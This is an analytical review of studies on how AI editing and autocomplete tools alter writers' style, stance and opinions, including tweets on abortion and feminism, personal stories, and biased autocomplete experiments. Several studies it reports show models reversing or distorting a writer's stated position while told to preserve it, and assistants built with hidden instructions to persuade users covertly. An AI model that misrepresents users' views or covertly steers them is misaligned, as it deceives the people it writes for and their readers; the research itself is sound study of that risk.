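This arithmetic resolves only part of the conflict, because positive tweets also became more neutral in the tweet study. If the original had 30 positive words and 24 negative ones, the same percentage increases would give 45 and about 31. The balance would rise from +6 to +14, further from neutral.

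Differences between the texts probably explain the rest. Angry or excited tweets contain plenty of emotion for a model to tone down. Student essays about transport start out fairly calm, so a model has less emotion to remove and more room to add words that an emotion list will count. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, which the team used, classes "benefit" as positive and "danger" as negative, so an essay that mentions more benefits and dangers will score as more emotional, even if it reads like a policy report.

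This would also explain why emotional and analytical language increased together, which the team finds curious. LIWC's score for analytical thinking depends on small grammatical words and falls when a text has many pronouns. A model that replaces "I would not get in one myself" with "The cars are a danger to passengers" removes "I" and "myself" and adds the negative word "danger". Both scores can go up, although the new sentence has less feeling.

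### High similarity and changed meaning

The findings of Sourati and colleagues and Abdulhai's team also appear to conflict. Both groups used embeddings, but Sourati and colleagues took similarities above 0.95 as a sign that their rewrites had kept the original content, while Abdulhai's team reported large changes in meaning. Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts, because a model told to rephrase a text is meant to keep its content, while a model told to revise an essay in line with expert criticism is meant to improve its arguments. The texts also differ, since Sourati's similarity figures come from short fiction.

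But the numbers themselves are closer than the two descriptions suggest. For two embeddings of length 1, the distance between them follows directly from their similarity:

distance = √(2 − 2 × similarity)

A similarity of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a distance of

√(2 − 1.90) ≈ 0.32

With feedback, the minimal edits by gpt-5-mini and Gemini shifted the essays by 0.294 and 0.312 on MiniLM's scale. The match is only rough because the two teams used different embedding models, and the maps in the essay study reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, which makes distances look shorter than they are. Even so, one team could call an edit highly similar to the original, while the other could call an edit of about the same size a large shift.

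Whether 0.32 is large depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two students' essays on self-driving cars have a similarity of 0.90 (an invented figure), which corresponds to a distance of about 0.45. An edit that moves an essay by 0.32 is then about 70% as large as the distance between the two essays. That is small compared with the distance to an essay about cookery, but substantial for a researcher studying how the students differ.

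The direction of the shifts matters too, and a similarity score for each pair of texts contains no information about it. If 86 essays each moved 0.32 in random directions, their average position would move by only about

0.32 ÷ √86 ≈ 0.03

If all the essays moved in the same direction, their average would move by the full 0.32. Abdulhai's team found that the models mostly shifted essays in one direction, while the writers' own revisions made smaller shifts in many directions. The maps may exaggerate this pattern somewhat, because they show the two directions in which the texts vary most, and a style change common to hundreds of edited essays is likely to be one of them.

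Neither measure can establish whether an essay still makes the writer's point. Embeddings respond to style as well as content, so a consistent shift might mean mostly that the essays became more formal. Swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence would hardly change the similarity of a whole essay. The writers are the best judges of whether an edit preserves their point. A good test would show each author the edited version soon after they wrote the original and ask them to mark every claim they would not have made.

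## Stance in improved posts on abortion, gun control and other disputes

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) counted how many social media posts changed sides after AI editing, which nobody did for the student essays. Nine language models were told to write or improve posts on 13 disputed topics while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Posts against feminism often came back in favour of it, but posts in favour almost never came back against it. Most of the models pushed posts about atheism from for to against. The edits to these posts leaned toward particular sides, whereas heavy AI users in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tended to end up with neutral essays.

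The team, from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany and the Oxford Internet Institute, also built a mathematical model of what happens when many people on a social network use such a tool. The evidence that the edits lean is good, but the size of the lean is uncertain. The claim that a network amplifies the lean rests on assumptions the team has not tested on a real platform.

### The texts and the requests

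The team used two collections of texts that people had labelled as for or against a topic. One contains tweets from 2016 about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from websites about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Abortion is in both, so there are 13 topics in total.

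The models had to improve the tweets and turn the website sentences into posts. For tweets, the request was to "improve" the post, make it "more engaging" or write "a more polished version". Every model also received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's request, to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning" and to limit them to two or three sentences.

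All of these go beyond light editing. The length limit even encourages additions, since many of the originals are only one sentence long. The team also didn't have human editors do the same task for comparison.

### From a text to a number between 0 and 1

The team gave every text a stance score, where 0 means against and 1 means in favour. They chose embedding models that accept an instruction, and used one that directed the models to focus on whether a text supports or opposes the topic, so that the embeddings would reflect stance as well as topic.

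For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of all the human texts in favour and, separately, of all those against. A new text gets a score from its similarity to each average:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*f* − *a*) ÷ *T*))

Here *f* is the post's similarity to the average text in favour, *a* is its similarity to the average text against, and *T* sets how sharply the score changes with the difference between them. For example, if *T* is 0.02, an invented post with *f* = 0.62 and *a* = 0.60 scores 0.73, because the difference divided by *T* is 1. If a rewrite raises *f* to 0.65 and leaves *a* unchanged, the score rises to 0.92.

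The team did this with five embedding models and averaged the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The combined score put 87% of the tweets and 90% of the website sentences on the side that human annotators had chosen. It was least accurate on feminism, at 82%.

The shift for one edit is the new score minus the old one, *y* − *x*. To estimate the average shift for a model on a topic, the team fitted a regression:

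*y* − *x* = α + γ × (original stance) + text effect + prompt effect + error

The text and prompt effects account for the same post appearing many times, in several versions and under three different requests. The team reports the intercept, α, as the directional shift.

### Which posts changed sides

The clearest results are the shares of texts that crossed 0.5. This table gives the lowest and highest share among the nine models.

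| Topic | Against, then in favour | In favour, then against |
|---|---|---|
| *Improved tweets* | | |
| Feminism | 17–61% | 0–4% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 15–57% | 1–6% |
| Abortion | 6–18% | 1–5% |
| Hillary Clinton | 2–16% | 1–4% |
| Donald Trump | 4–12% | 3–10% |
| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% |
| *Posts drafted from website sentences* | | |
| Abortion | 18–44% | 2–4% |
| Gun control | 15–37% | 0–3% |
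| Marijuana legalisation | 15–33% | 1–2% |
| Nuclear energy | 9–29% | 0–2% |
| Minimum wage | 8–27% | 0–3% |
| School uniforms | 4–17% | 2–6% |
| Cloning | 4–8% | 3–6% |
| Death penalty | 0–2% | 11–23% |

On feminism, gun control and the death penalty, nearly all the crossings went one way in every model. Noise in the scores can't easily explain this, because it would make texts cross in both directions at similar rates, which is roughly what happened with Trump and cloning.

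The climate figures deserve less weight. The scoring method classified 92% of those tweets correctly, but its average F1 for the two sides was only 0.80. A gap like that usually means one side is rare, so the 57% may come from a small number of sceptical tweets.

In one tweet, the writer sarcastically told the United Nations that ice cracking in summer was very alarming, and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's version reported new research on thinning Arctic ice, called it alarming, and ended with a hashtag for climate action. The score rose from 0.21 to 0.97. The model had taken the sarcasm literally and replaced the hashtag, which was the only part of the tweet that made the writer's view unmistakable.

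The models differed a good deal in how often they did this. The next table shows the share of texts that changed sides in the usual direction for each topic.

| Model | Feminism (to in favour) | Gun control (to in favour) | Death penalty (to against) | Atheism (to against) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 32% | 22% | 19% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 32% | 23% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
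| Gemma 3 27B | 51% | 15% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% | 22% | 14% | 11% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36% | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 30% | 18% | 17% | 5% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 19% | 21% | 11% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17% | 37% | 13% | 4% |

The larger versions of Gemma and Llama changed the stance of fewer posts than the smaller ones did, but Qwen's larger version changed more on feminism and atheism. The newest model, gpt-5.6-luna, did better than most, and on atheism the few posts that switched sides leaned slightly the other way (4% to in favour and 2% to against). It still turned a fifth of the sentences against gun control into posts that scored as supporting it.

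Abortion is the only topic on which the tasks can be compared. All nine models moved more texts to the pro-choice side when drafting a post from a sentence than when improving a tweet (1.7 to 3.3 times as many). This may be because drafting gives a model more freedom. But the sentences also came from a different source, and the scoring method was less accurate on them (84%, against 88% for the tweets).

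On most topics, the large majority of posts stayed on the side they started on. Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, write that the models "consistently changed the direction of social media posts", which could be misread as meaning that most posts switched sides.

### Whether models pass on their own opinions

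An obvious explanation is that each model edits toward its own leaning. To check, the team asked each model to write a statement on each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored the statement in the same way. Across the combinations of model and topic, there was a moderate positive correlation between a model's stated opinion and the shift it introduced, so models seem to pass on their own leanings to some extent.

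Atheism doesn't fit the explanation at all. The models' own statements about it were favourable, yet most of their edits pushed posts against it.

Tone might explain the atheism result better. In the paper's examples, the tweets for atheism reject or mock Christian belief, while those against it are mostly devotional. A model can make a devotional tweet more engaging by adding warmth. When a tweet mocks religion, toning down the harsh language removes the mockery, and the tweet's argument with it. A model rewrote one tweet saying that Jesus was never real as a remark on how his story continues to inspire people.

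The same thing could be happening with feminism, if tweets against it tend to be ruder than tweets for it. This is speculation, but the team could test it with their existing data by scoring the original tweets for hostility and checking whether the polite ones shift less in stance. If they do, the lean comes largely from differences in politeness, and it would work against whichever side argues more rudely.

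### Problems with the measure

The stance score measures confidence, not strength of opinion. It is high when a text resembles typical texts in favour, and a clear sentence resembles them more than a muddled one does. In another of the paper's examples, someone jokingly asks Clinton's campaign to stop emailing but promises to vote for her anyway. The improved version keeps the joke and the promise, but the score rises from 0.72 to 0.98. The atheism score for a tweet from someone tired of being asked whether they will become a vicar falls from 0.23 to 0.06, although the writer expresses no view on atheism in either version.

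If editing only made posts clearer, scores on both sides would move away from the middle. Whether this shows up as a directional shift depends on how the team coded original stance in the regression. Suppose edits push every post 0.08 further toward its own side. If the two stances are coded as −½ and +½, the intercept is the average of both groups:

α = (0.08 − 0.08) ÷ 2 = 0

If posts against are coded 0 and posts in favour 1, the intercept α is the average shift of the posts against, −0.08. Reversing the codes makes it +0.08. Either coding would make an edit that favours neither side look biased. The paper describes α as the average over all pairs, which fits a coding of −0.5 and +0.5, but it describes original stance only as "a binary variable", and many statistics programs use 0 and 1 by default.

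The shares of texts that changed sides are better evidence of a lean than the intercepts are, because they don't involve the regression and so avoid this problem. Greater clarity alone also shouldn't move a post from one side to the other.

Yet the team left those posts out of the main analysis because they thought people would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts their views. This probably makes the main estimates too small. A post that starts at 0.40 can rise by at most 0.10 before the team excludes it, but it can fall by 0.40. With Gemma 3 12B, the exclusion removed 61% of the edits to tweets against feminism. The team repeated the analysis with these posts included and reached the same overall conclusions.

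People might not catch every reversal. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) found in *Reactive Writers* that people writing with AI suggestions did not notice the AI's influence and felt in full control of the text. Most people would presumably notice a hashtag that contradicts them, but a reversed implication in the middle of a smooth sentence is easier to miss.

A harder problem is that the team checked the accuracy of the scores only on human writing. Models tend to write in a warm, upbeat style. If human posts in favour of things are also more upbeat, text polished by a model will resemble them whatever it argues. That could explain why the team found a lean toward "in favour" on most topics. It might even explain the exceptions, since warm language about faith resembles posts against atheism, and compassionate language resembles arguments against the death penalty.

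The team ran one check on whether the scores track politics. They added a line to Gemma's system prompt, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent, and the shifts changed as expected. The lean toward the pro-choice side weakened and then reversed as the line became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to political content, but they could still all be off by the same amount in one direction. This check can't rule out such an error in the shift measured under the ordinary prompt.

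The examples show that at least some of the reversals are real. In one, the original tweet had a hashtag calling abortion murder, and Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite had a pro-choice hashtag. Human readers could estimate what share of the recorded reversals are real by labeling a few hundred pairs without knowing which text was the original. Tsirtsis and colleagues list the lack of human participants among the study's limitations.

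### How a network could enlarge a small shift

A small lean in each post might matter more if people then form their opinions from edited posts. To study this, the team adapted a standard model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone starts with an initial opinion between 0 and 1. At each step, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of that initial opinion and the opinions their neighbours in the network express:

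new opinion = λ × (initial opinion) + (1 − λ) × (average of neighbours' opinions as posted)

The weight λ measures stubbornness, from 0 for someone who adopts the average of what they read to 1 for someone who never changes their mind. Some neighbours can count for more than others in that average. The team adds an AI that edits each opinion before it reaches the reader, so a neighbour who holds opinion *x* appears to hold *f*(*x*).

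Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, and the AI turns *x* into 0.9*x* + 0.08. A single edit moves a post from 0.5 to

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.53

which is a shift of 0.03. After reading such posts, everyone's opinion becomes

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524

In the next round people post from 0.524 instead of 0.5. The AI edits those posts to about 0.552, and opinions rise to 0.541. The AI keeps adding its push to opinions that already contain its earlier pushes. Each increase is 0.72 times the previous one (0.8 for the weight on neighbours, times the 0.9 in the edit), so opinions eventually settle. At that point the new opinion equals the old one:

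*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.08)

0.28*x* = 0.164

*x* ≈ 0.586

The total shift is 0.086, nearly three times the effect of a single edit. Readers of the posts would see an even larger shift, with an average stance of 0.9 × 0.586 + 0.08 ≈ 0.607, although the writers' own average is 0.586.

This edit moves a post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so only a post that starts at 0.8 stays unchanged. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an invisible neighbour whom everyone listens to and who never changes their mind. In this example, the neighbour's opinion is 0.8.

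When everyone is equally stubborn and the influence people exert balances out across the network, the team proves a general formula for the change in the average opinion. With an edit of the form *mx* + *b*, it is

(1 − λ) ÷ (1 − *m*(1 − λ))

times the average shift from a single edit. In the example this is 0.8 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 2.86. The answer is very sensitive to stubbornness, as the same edit shows with other values of λ:

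| Weight on initial opinion (λ) | Final shift in opinion | Compared with one edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.197 | 6.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.086 | 2.9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.027 | 0.9 times |
| 0.8 | 0.007 | 0.2 times |

Once people give their initial opinion about half the weight, there is no amplification. The network then dampens the bias.

### Simulations on real networks

For a more realistic test, the team ran the model on parts of the real Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus networks. The Twitter network has about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line edit with curves fitted to how Gemma 3 12B had changed texts on each topic. The users' starting opinions were still invented, each chosen at random from a cluster around either 0.25 or 0.75.

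Only some users had AI edit their posts. In the main example, on abortion, 40% of users started on the pro-choice side, and the average stubbornness was 0.3. The average opinion stayed on the pro-life side without AI, but moved steadily toward the pro-choice side as the share of users with the tool grew.

In the worked example, 60% of people use the tool and every person's neighbours are a representative mix. Opinions then settle at about 0.558 instead of 0.586. People who don't use the tool move as far as those who do, because they read the same posts.

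With 60% of users adopting the tool, the team varied users' stubbornness and the starting balance of opinion. In the most extreme case, the average opinion on abortion shifted by about nine times the average effect of a single edit, which could still be a modest change if that effect is tiny. Shifts were largest when users were easily influenced, opinion was almost evenly split, and the AI favoured the slightly smaller side.

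In another version, users became less stubborn when people around them disagreed, and those with strong opinions used the tool less. The average opinion shifted further in the AI's direction when these users cut back more. The paper doesn't explain this odd result, since fewer edited posts should mean less influence.

### What the amplification depends on

Low stubbornness values matter most. A value of 0.2 or 0.3 may be reasonable for a new question on which people have barely formed a view, such as a planning dispute. It seems too low for abortion, since many people have held the same position for decades and have already heard most of the arguments.

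The simulations also assume that users who adopt the tool accept every edit in all 100 rounds, and that readers take each edited post as exactly what its author thinks. Writers who tone down posts that overstate their views would interrupt the build-up, as would readers who discount posts that sound like AI.

People in the model also hear about the topic only from one another on the platform. News, events and conversations elsewhere would each dilute the AI's influence in the same way as lower adoption.

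The simulations treat a post's stance score as the opinion a reader absorbs. Editing raised the score of the joke about Clinton's emails from 0.72 to 0.98, so in the simulation the edited joke would pull readers considerably harder toward Clinton. It is hard to believe that it would affect real readers this way. If much of the measured shift is clarity or tone, the simulations amplify a change that may not persuade anyone.

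The model could also understate amplification, because it assumes that using the tool has no direct effect on the writer's own opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that AI suggestions can nudge even the views of people who ignore them. The simulations are best read as showing how amplification could happen, not as a forecast of how far opinion on abortion or gun control will move.

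### Grok's explanations of posts on X

A platform can also introduce a lean through the instructions it gives a model. X's "Explain this post" feature uses xAI's model Grok to give readers background on someone else's post. The team recreated the feature from X's published prompt and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets, collecting 1,170 one-sentence claims. Another model, gpt-5.4, judged which side each claim supported. Grok's claims supported the pro-choice tweets 35% of the time and opposed them 10% of the time, while most of its claims about the pro-life tweets supported them and only 4% opposed them. In the team's statistical model, Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one, with a range of 9 to 38 points. The team then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. The imbalance was no longer statistically significant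 when they removed the one that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary". The evidence that this guideline matters is strong for these tweets, but they are all about abortion and date from 2016. The workshop version of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* concludes more generally that platforms can easily control such biases by changing a model's instructions.

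### European Union law

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a writing tool that tilts people's posts is problematic but legal in the European Union. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they test them, but it is unclear whether this includes testing for a lean in edited text. Its stricter rules on systemic risk are aimed at things like illegal or discriminatory content, and its rules on influencing elections cover only systems intended for that purpose. The duty to disclose AI-generated text applies mainly to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and doesn't apply if a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Digital Services Act looks more promising because it requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks to civic debate and elections. But the team doubts that a court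 would count biased editing as such a risk without evidence that it changes opinions or votes, which their own simulations can't provide. The title of the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* is somewhat firmer than the paper, which leaves open that both laws could apply if further research showed such an effect.

### LinkedIn's change of tool

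The paper's main real-life example of post editing was LinkedIn's "enhance your post" tool, which the company has since withdrawn. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reported in July that LinkedIn was replacing it with a tool that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice. LinkedIn announced the change as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content, not as a response to worries about bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test a proofreading request. In the student essays, grammar edits without the expert's feedback changed far less than rewrites did, which suggests that the new tool should shift stance much less than a request to make a post more engaging.

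## Whether instructions and human review prevent the changes

Writers who want AI to change their wording but not the views they express can tell the model what to preserve and check the result before using it. Both safeguards reduce the changes somewhat, but neither reliably prevents them. Checking is unreliable partly because people approve most AI text with few corrections, and partly because some AI suggestions shift the opinion that the writer is checking the text against.

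### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The stories averaged 244 words and came mostly from Reddit, oral histories and a collection of written recollections. In three separate requests, van Nuenen asked each model to improve every story "while preserving its meaning", to improve it "while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone", and simply to rewrite it.

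Van Nuenen compared the versions on 13 markers of style: two for function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), five for vocabulary, three for sentence length and punctuation, and one each for contractions, first-person words and emotion words. When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each marker in the same direction as one another, on average. They used fewer function words, contractions and first-person words. They used longer and more varied words, more emotion words, and many more commas and dashes.

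The table gives the average size of these changes in standard deviations (Cohen's d), ignoring their direction. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Model | Improve | Rewrite | Improve, keeping the voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 1.57 | 0.97 |

Asking the models to keep the writer's voice reduced the changes by about a third. The choice of model mattered more, since GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without this instruction than the other two models did with it.

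A large effect in standard deviations can be a small change in the text. When the models improved the stories, first-person words fell by 0.57 standard deviations but only 8.6%, so a story with 24 such words would lose about two.

Van Nuenen concludes that users can control what a model adds better than what it removes. The clearest evidence is that the voice instruction cut the increase in emotion words by about 55%, but cut the loss of first-person words and function words by only 10 to 15%. The paper's figures contradict its claim that the loss of contractions is also hard to prevent with instructions. With the voice instruction, the average loss of contractions fell to about zero, and GPT-5.4 and Claude used slightly more of them than the writers had. Contractions may be easy for a model to recognise as part of someone's voice.

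In Claude's case, the instruction to preserve the writer's voice also made the stories more alike. Of the 58 features of style van Nuenen measured, Claude's plain improvements reduced the variation between stories on 45, and its voice-preserving versions reduced it on 55. One writer described feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness" after messaging a stranger who seemed unhappy. Claude's voice-preserving version, which reads like a literary essay by someone else, added "Something inside me shifted" and made the writer "quietly happy". The model may have taken "voice" to mean a strong personal style in general, though van Nuenen's data can't establish the cause.

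An instruction to keep the writer's voice and meaning is vague, and models that were given it still moved posts on abortion and gun control toward one side. Limiting the task seems to work better, judging by the grammar-only edits to the student essays.

### Describing events or looking back on them

Van Nuenen also examined narrative stance, which is how a narrator relates to the events in a story. (This has nothing to do with being for or against something.) A narrator can describe events as they happened or look back on them from a distance, and can give reasons or only a general interpretation. Suppose someone writes:

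> I walked out because he kept shouting at my sister.

A model might return:

> Looking back, I realize the situation had become unbearable.

Both invented sentences explain why the narrator left. The original contains an accusation that one person wronged another, while the second mentions only a "situation", so a reader can no longer judge whether the narrator was right to leave.

The models tended to make this kind of change. The table shows the average effect across the three models, where a minus sign means the feature became rarer.

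| Feature | Improve | Improve, keeping the voice |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses about actions or perceptions | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| First-person actions ("I walked") | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Words for causes ("because") | −0.47 | −0.39 |
| Hindsight ("looking back") | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Abstract nouns ("situation") | +0.58 | +0.14 |

The voice instruction almost eliminated the loss of action clauses and prevented most of the increase in abstract nouns. It had much less effect on the changes in causes and hindsight. So whether a change is an addition or a removal is only a rough guide to whether an instruction can control it.

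The loss of causal words may be smaller than it looks, because van Nuenen counted them per sentence. When asked only to improve the stories, Claude added nine sentences on average, mostly by splitting long ones. A story with three uses of "because" in 12 sentences has a rate of 0.25 per sentence. If Claude keeps all three but splits the story into 21 sentences, the rate falls to 0.14. GPT-5.4 and Claude also shortened the sentences when asked to keep the writer's voice, which could partly explain why that instruction seemed to have so little effect on causal words. Counting them per 100 words would avoid the problem.

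The study had no human editors for comparison and no readers to judge whether a story still sounded like its writer. It also didn't measure moral content.

### Rephrasing tools compared with language models

*Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2025) compares dedicated writing tools with general-purpose models. Four commercial tools (Grammarly, Wordtune, Quillbot and Rephrase) and six language models rephrased 819 paragraphs from eight kinds of text, including news, novels, social media and speeches.

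On average, the tools' versions had an embedding similarity of 0.943 to the originals, compared with 0.906 for the models. The tools reduced the total number of different words in the collection by 2.5%, while the models reduced it by 10.0%. But these averages hide large differences within each group:

| Tool or model | Similarity | Change in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | 0.987 | −0.7% |
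| Wordtune | 0.954 | −7.2% |
| Quillbot | 0.938 | −2.8% |
| Rephrase | 0.892 | +0.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.942 | −2.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.925 | +4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.913 | +4.5% |
| Aya-23 | 0.898 | −19.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.886 | −28.9% |
| Llama 3 | 0.873 | −18.4% |

GPT-4o mini performed about as well as the average tool, and Rephrase did worse than the average model. The three small open models accounted for the large loss of vocabulary, and they also shortened the texts. Which product is used therefore matters more than whether it is a writing tool or a language model.

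Grammarly probably did well because it rewrote so little. Excluding very common words, its versions shared 90% of their distinct words with the originals, which suggests that most of its suggestions were corrections. The tested versions included every suggestion, but a real user could reject some and stay closer to the original.

Tools and models had almost the same average similarity on academic papers (0.947 and 0.943), but the gap was much wider on social media posts (0.940 and 0.881). Someone polishing an informal post therefore has more to gain from choosing a cautious tool.

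Wang and Spitz tested five prompts for language models. Four asked the models to preserve the text's meaning or main content, or described them as able to do so. They found that no prompt consistently led to smaller changes in vocabulary or length. Their measures can't show whether any tool preserved a text's moral concerns or its position on an issue.

### Editing an AI draft by hand

The other safeguard is for the writer to correct the AI's text. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can do this when style matters to them. The team preregistered the study, recording its hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

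The 81 participants each chose six kinds of personal writing from a list that included wedding vows and letters of apology. They wrote two of the six texts alone. For the other four, they supplied some details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited the draft to sound like themselves. Some edits were very specific, such as changing "cozy" to "comfortable" or reducing "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man".

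The team measured style with an embedding model that gives similar vectors to texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations toward the participants' own writing and 0.41 away from typical AI text, but the edited drafts were still closer to AI text than to the participants' own writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. Edited drafts by different people also resembled one another more than the same people's unaided texts did.

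The participants, however, rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the measured similarity (0.24), so they seem to have misjudged how closely the drafts matched their style. Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have overlooked signs of AI style, or the embeddings may capture features that people don't consider part of their own style.

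The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the participants. The team had only two unaided texts from each person, both written for different tasks from the edited drafts. A person's wedding vows may not sound much like their apologies even without AI. The similarity between each person's two unaided texts would be a more realistic target for the edited drafts than a perfect match.

The AI wrote these drafts from notes rather than editing human drafts. Someone who asks a model to edit a finished text starts with more of their own wording and can compare the two versions, which should make unwanted changes easier to find. The study also concerns style, and a person might miss a typical AI phrase but still notice a changed opinion.

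### Approving AI versions of political opinions

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether human review stops AI from distorting the opinions people express. In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each rated their agreement with three political proposals from 0 to 100, then listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph for each proposal. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and the participants had to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

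The writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were minor. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI version to their own. About half of the time, they said they preferred it because it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 3.7 points less angry when they used AI. Across 20 such ratings, the average change was 10.5 points when the model had only the writer's level of agreement, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph and 4.8 when it rewrote one. So giving a model a complete text reduces the changes by about half.

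The shift toward more extreme opinions seems to conflict with the study on money and happiness, in which heavy AI users wrote neutral essays. A likely reason is that Röttger's participants always gave the model a position to argue for, whereas some of the essay writers asked it for ideas.

Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against what participants had written, which may not exactly match what participants thought. People sometimes write hesitantly about views they hold firmly, and a more forceful AI version could then be more accurate. The participants' ratings of their own agreement can be used to check this. Most participants, however, said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme.

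Warnings did not help in a second study of 669 writers. Some writers saw a warning before editing and again before choosing a version. One such warning was that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw a warning edited no more often than those who didn't, and they chose the AI version about as often.

The team then tried a 113-word instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. The shift toward extremity was 7.4 points in one group and 6.2 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The team had more success training a model on the readers' ratings and using it to pick, from several AI paragraphs, one that misrepresented the writer's position less. This reduced the distortion, but people were less willing to accept the paragraphs it picked, so a company that sells writing tools may have little reason to adopt this method.

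More demanding review can help. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for a piece of academic writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41%, and were no less likely to accept the good ones, though many of their justifications were superficial. This method would be hard to apply to a rephrased paragraph, where the changes aren't listed separately. The flaws were also errors such as invented references, which may be easier to recognise than a change in moral emphasis.

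### When the writer's opinion changes too

Human review assumes that the writer has a fixed opinion to compare the text with. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two experiments in *Science Advances* that cast doubt on this assumption. Participants wrote short essays in an editor that the researchers had set up to suggest continuations favouring one side.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. Afterwards, their opinions were almost half a point more favourable to testing, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and their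 opinions shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the effect.

The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted no suggestions. This group was self-selected, but people who reject suggestions probably tend to disagree with them, which would make a shift toward the AI's side harder to find.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, this time with suggestions from GPT-4. They had given their opinions weeks earlier. People who saw biased suggestions moved toward the position those suggestions favored, while those who wrote alone did not. Telling people about the bias beforehand or afterwards made no difference. According to Science News, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

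*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), an earlier experiment, found smaller effects on opinions. The 1,506 participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant argued for one side were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that side in their own posts. In a later survey, 45% of those with an assistant that favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations in both directions.

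If a writer's opinion changes during writing, the text can match their new opinion but not their original one. Suppose someone whose support for a policy is 2 on a five-point scale writes an essay with AI suggestions that readers would place at 3, and their own opinion moves to 2.5. If researchers then ask whether the essay represents their view, it is half a point from their current opinion but a full point from their original one. A writer's approval is therefore weak evidence that the AI didn't change their message, including for the paragraphs that Röttger's participants said reflected their opinions better.

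A change of opinion isn't necessarily bad. People often change their minds while writing, sometimes because they come across a good argument, and the resulting essay may be sincere. But it still may not show what its writer would have said without AI assistance.

### Assistants that nobody set up to persuade

Both teams built their assistants to argue for one side, so their results show the effects biased suggestions can have, but not the usual effects of ordinary ones. Jakesch's team first gave GPT-3 a single hidden instruction to argue for a particular view, but when people argued strongly for the opposite view, its suggestions took their side. The team then added a second hidden instruction just before the last sentence the person had written. In the final version, 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side.

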